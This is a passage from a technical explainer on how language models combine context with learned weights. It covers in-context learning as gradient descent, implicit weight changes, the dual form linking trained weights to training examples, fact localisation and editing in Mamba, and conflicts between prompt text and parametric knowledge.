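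The simplest case has theoretical support. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves its title claim for one layer of linear attention. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a theorem of this kind assumes Gaussian inputs. The survey also notes that when each token can attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models, the construction takes its gradient steps one example at a time and may never reach the best solution.

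For language models trained on ordinary text, the evidence is mostly against the idea that in-context learning works like gradient descent. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared LLaMA-7B's answers when the prompt contained up to eight examples with its answers after fine-tuning on the same examples. The two methods' lists of the ten most likely tokens overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in a different order. After fine-tuning on eight examples, the model sorted news articles by topic with 42% accuracy. With 512 examples it reached 69%, which was comparable to in-context learning with far fewer.

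Shen and colleagues also point out that the order of examples affects a language model's answers but not a gradient step taken on the whole set. Even fine-tuning methods that can depend on order were less sensitive to it than in-context learning. This is good evidence that in-context learning isn't exactly equivalent to gradient descent.

Their argument from the weights seems less convincing. The construction needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and LLaMA's matrices have far fewer zeros. But only the product of the two matrices affects the attention, and two matrices with no zero entries can have a product that is mostly zeros.

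The experiments also don't rule out gradient descent on some smaller model inside the network. Shen and colleagues tried fine-tuning only the value weights of one layer, where earlier work suggested such a model might be, and still found a clear difference. They couldn't test every subset of weights, so they describe the question as open.

### Context as an implicit weight change

More recent work looks for an equivalence that holds in any transformer. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by an ordinary feedforward network with first weight matrix $W$. Suppose the attention layer outputs $a$ for a token without the context and $a'$ with it. The block would give the same output without the context if its first matrix changed by

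$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a'-a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

For example, let $W$ be the single row (2, 3), $a$ be (1, 0) and $a'$ be (1, 1). The row returns 5 with the context ($a'$) and 2 without it ($a$). The formula gives a change of (3, 0), and the new row (5, 3) returns 5 without the context.

The equivalence is exact as long as $a$ isn't zero. In a ten-layer transformer that Dherin and colleagues trained on linear regression, the outputs of the two computations differed by about 10⁻⁶. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for a block modelled on Google's Gemma, if certain internal values aren't zero. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to every position in the text and to later blocks, and Innocenti and Achour check it there on simple regression tasks.

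This is a limited explanation. Calculating the weight change requires first running the attention layer on the context to get $a'$, and the network itself never makes the change. The formula also works for recurrent layers, or any other layer that can take a context, so it can't show what is special about attention. Dherin and colleagues also write the changes as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of weight changes can be written this way.

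Their comparison with real fine-tuning is more informative. In the regression tasks, the implicit changes pointed in nearly the same direction as the weight changes from fine-tuning. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, derive a similar correspondence for prompts that contain past answers and their scores. This correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions, so they measure separately how well it holds in practice.

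The weight change equivalent to a context also depends on the token. In the example, a token with an $a$ of (0, 1) and the same $a'$ gives a change of (0, 2) instead of (3, 0). Dherin and colleagues therefore looked for one compromise change that would work for many tokens. In a one-layer transformer for linear regression, a change fitted to enough tokens also worked well for new tokens. It isn't clear that this would work for a long document in a large language model.

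Even when an explanation describes the context as a weight change, the slow weights partly determine that change, because $W$ appears in its formula. With a $W$ twice as large, the same attention outputs amount to twice as large a change.

### Tracing slow weights back to training examples

If part of the explanation is in the slow weights, someone might want to know which training examples put it there. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, show that a linear layer trained by gradient descent has an exact answer in principle. Each training step adds the outer product of an error signal $e_t$ and the layer's input $x_t$, where $e_t$ is the direction in which the layer's output should change, multiplied by the learning rate. After $T$ training inputs,

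$$W=W_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\,x_t^\top,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Wx=W_0x+\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\,(x_t^\top x)$$

The sum on the right is linear attention over the whole training history, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values and the new input as the query. The same regrouping, done in the opposite direction, turns linear attention into a fast-weight matrix.

Suppose a layer starts with the row (0.1, 0.2) and is trained on two inputs, (1, 0) with an error signal of 0.5 and (0.6, 0.8) with an error signal of −0.2. The trained row is (0.48, 0.04). For a new input (1, 0), the layer returns 0.48, which is the sum of 0.1 from the initial weights, 0.5 from the first training input and −0.12 from the second.

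A transformer computes its keys, values and queries with linear layers of this kind. Its attention therefore involves two retrievals, one from the training data and one from the current text. Attention weights show only the retrieval from the text.

Irie and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that recognized handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. They recorded all 384,000 inputs each layer received during training. For each test image, they added up the attention given to the training examples of each digit and checked which digit had the highest total.

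| Layer | Highest total matches the network's answer when it is right | Highest total matches the network's answer when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75.1% | 49.5% |
| Second | 78.8% | 52.9% |
| Third | 84.7% | 60.1% |

The totals are clearly related to the output, but for 40% of the network's mistakes, the last layer's totals point to a different digit from the one the network chose. One likely reason is that the totals leave out the error signals, which determine whether a training example pushes the output up or down. Irie and colleagues also tried multiplying the attention by the size of the error signals but found no consistent pattern, presumably because the size doesn't indicate the direction of the push.

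The method was more revealing when the network was trained on digits and then on pictures of clothing. Its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. In one case it mistook a 1 for a 3, and the training examples that received the most total attention in the last layer were dresses, which had the same label as the digit 3. The digit examples all remain in the equation's sum, and leaving out the clothing examples would restore the old weights exactly. The network's "forgetting" is therefore interference from later examples.

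Irie and colleagues also trained a small recurrent language model on Wikipedia articles. For a sentence about a warship, the three training passages that received the most attention were also about warships and had a similar structure. A similarly structured passage about a singer wasn't among them. These are selected examples, though, and the researchers didn't test whether removing the passages would change the prediction.

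### Why this doesn't scale easily

The method only works if engineers record a layer's inputs during training, so they can't apply it to a finished model. Irie and colleagues estimate that the inputs to one attention layer of GPT-3 would take up about 14 petabytes, for 300 billion tokens with 12,000 numbers each. The error signals would need additional space. Engineers could save storage by repeating the training and keeping only the highest scores, but they would have to pay for the training twice.

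Having many layers is a harder problem than storage, which may stop being an obstacle. The sum is exact for each linear layer separately, but the query in the second layer depends on the weights of the first, which were also learned from the whole training set. Each layer gives its own ranking of the training examples, and the equation doesn't show how to combine the rankings.

Even within one layer, a training example's term in the sum isn't the same as the effect of training on that example. Its error signal depended on the weights at the time, which depended on all earlier examples, and training on it affected the error signals of later ones. Removing the example from training could therefore change many other terms. The delta rule causes a similar problem for fast weights. A fuzzy ARTMAP rule is much easier to trace, because with fast learning each end of a range is the value of a particular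 training example.

### Where a recurrent model recalls facts

Researchers can also look for learned facts in the finished weights, without tracing them to training examples. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) studied a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights. The model completes "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball", which is not in the prompt. An attribution method could correctly identify "Michael Jordan" as important, but the link to basketball has to come from the slow weights.

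To find where the model links Jordan to basketball, the researchers ran it on a similar prompt about Pelé, for which it answers "soccer". They then copied activations from the Jordan run into the Pelé run, one at a time, and measured how much each one restored "basketball". Across 400 facts, two places had a strong effect: the last token of the name in the early to middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in the later layers. Transformers show much the same pattern.

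They also edited facts by adding one outer product to a slow weight matrix. An edit might make the model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England" instead of "France". The prompt is the same before and after the edit, so the input can't explain the change. Across 2,000 examples, edits to early and middle layers often worked, carried over to other wordings and left related facts alone. Edits worked best in the matrix that produces each layer's output.

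A successful edit shows that these weights can determine the answer, but it doesn't show that the original fact was stored there. Sen Sharma and colleagues could insert facts by editing any of three matrices, in many layers. Facts also don't all seem to be stored in the same format. A linear formula could recover more than half of the answers for only 10 of 26 kinds of fact, compared with 11 in a transformer of similar size.

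The fast memory also plays a part, because it has to carry information about the name to the end of the prompt. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) tested this on 672 facts in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*. They calculated the layers' implicit attention and set chosen coefficients to zero. Cutting the connection from the name to the last token over nine consecutive layers clearly lowered the probability of the right answer, most strongly when those layers were somewhat past the middle of the model.

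Endy and colleagues then found that blocking only the slowest-fading third of the memory's channels had about the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest-fading third had little effect. So the slow weights that set the decay rates help determine which information reaches the end of the prompt.

They also found that in the original Mamba, stopping the last token from reading its own contribution in the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been. They have no explanation for this. It suggests that blocking a connection can do more than remove the information it carries, which is a reason for caution in interpreting such experiments.

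### When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

Editing a fact changes the slow weights while the prompt stays the same. Researchers can also keep the slow weights and write a prompt that contradicts them. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), which studies models that write code, describes a test in which researchers first ask a question on its own to get the model's learned answer. They then ask it again with contradictory context and record whether the model gives the learned answer, the answer from the context or something else.

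*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several earlier experiments, whose results vary widely. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in a passage, and models kept their learned answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages supporting a false answer, and models followed the passage 96% of the time. In 2022, Chen and colleagues supplied 50 to 100 passages per question, and models gave the learned answer less than 3.6% of the time. The quality and amount of text probably explain much of the difference, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

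Following the context isn't always right. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 questions that it was supposed to answer from its own knowledge, adding plausible text that contradicted that knowledge reduced its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. *Task Matters* (2025) also found the opposite problem, with models doing worse when a task required them to follow a text that contradicted what they had learned. Only tasks that needed no knowledge were unaffected.

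A transformer head labeled as handling context or memory on one prompt may not have the same role on the next. Some earlier work identified separate "context heads" and "memory heads", but *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later experiments in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the conflict between the two sources.

The two fast stores in a hybrid model, the key-value cache and the recurrent state, also affect the answer differently. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that swapped these stores between runs. The models retrieved specific items from the cache, while the recurrent state influenced the language, persona and general subject of the output. The recurrent state kept features of items but did not preserve which features belonged together. Since these experiments concern information from the prompt,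 they don't show which store would override a fact learned in the slow weights.

Attention heat maps can mislead when the context conflicts with what the model has learned. Softmax weights add up to 1 even when the model answers entirely from learned knowledge, so the map always highlights something in the prompt. A user can check how much the context matters by measuring the probability of the answer with and without it. If the context raises the probability only from 0.85 to 0.90, most of the explanation lies outside the context.
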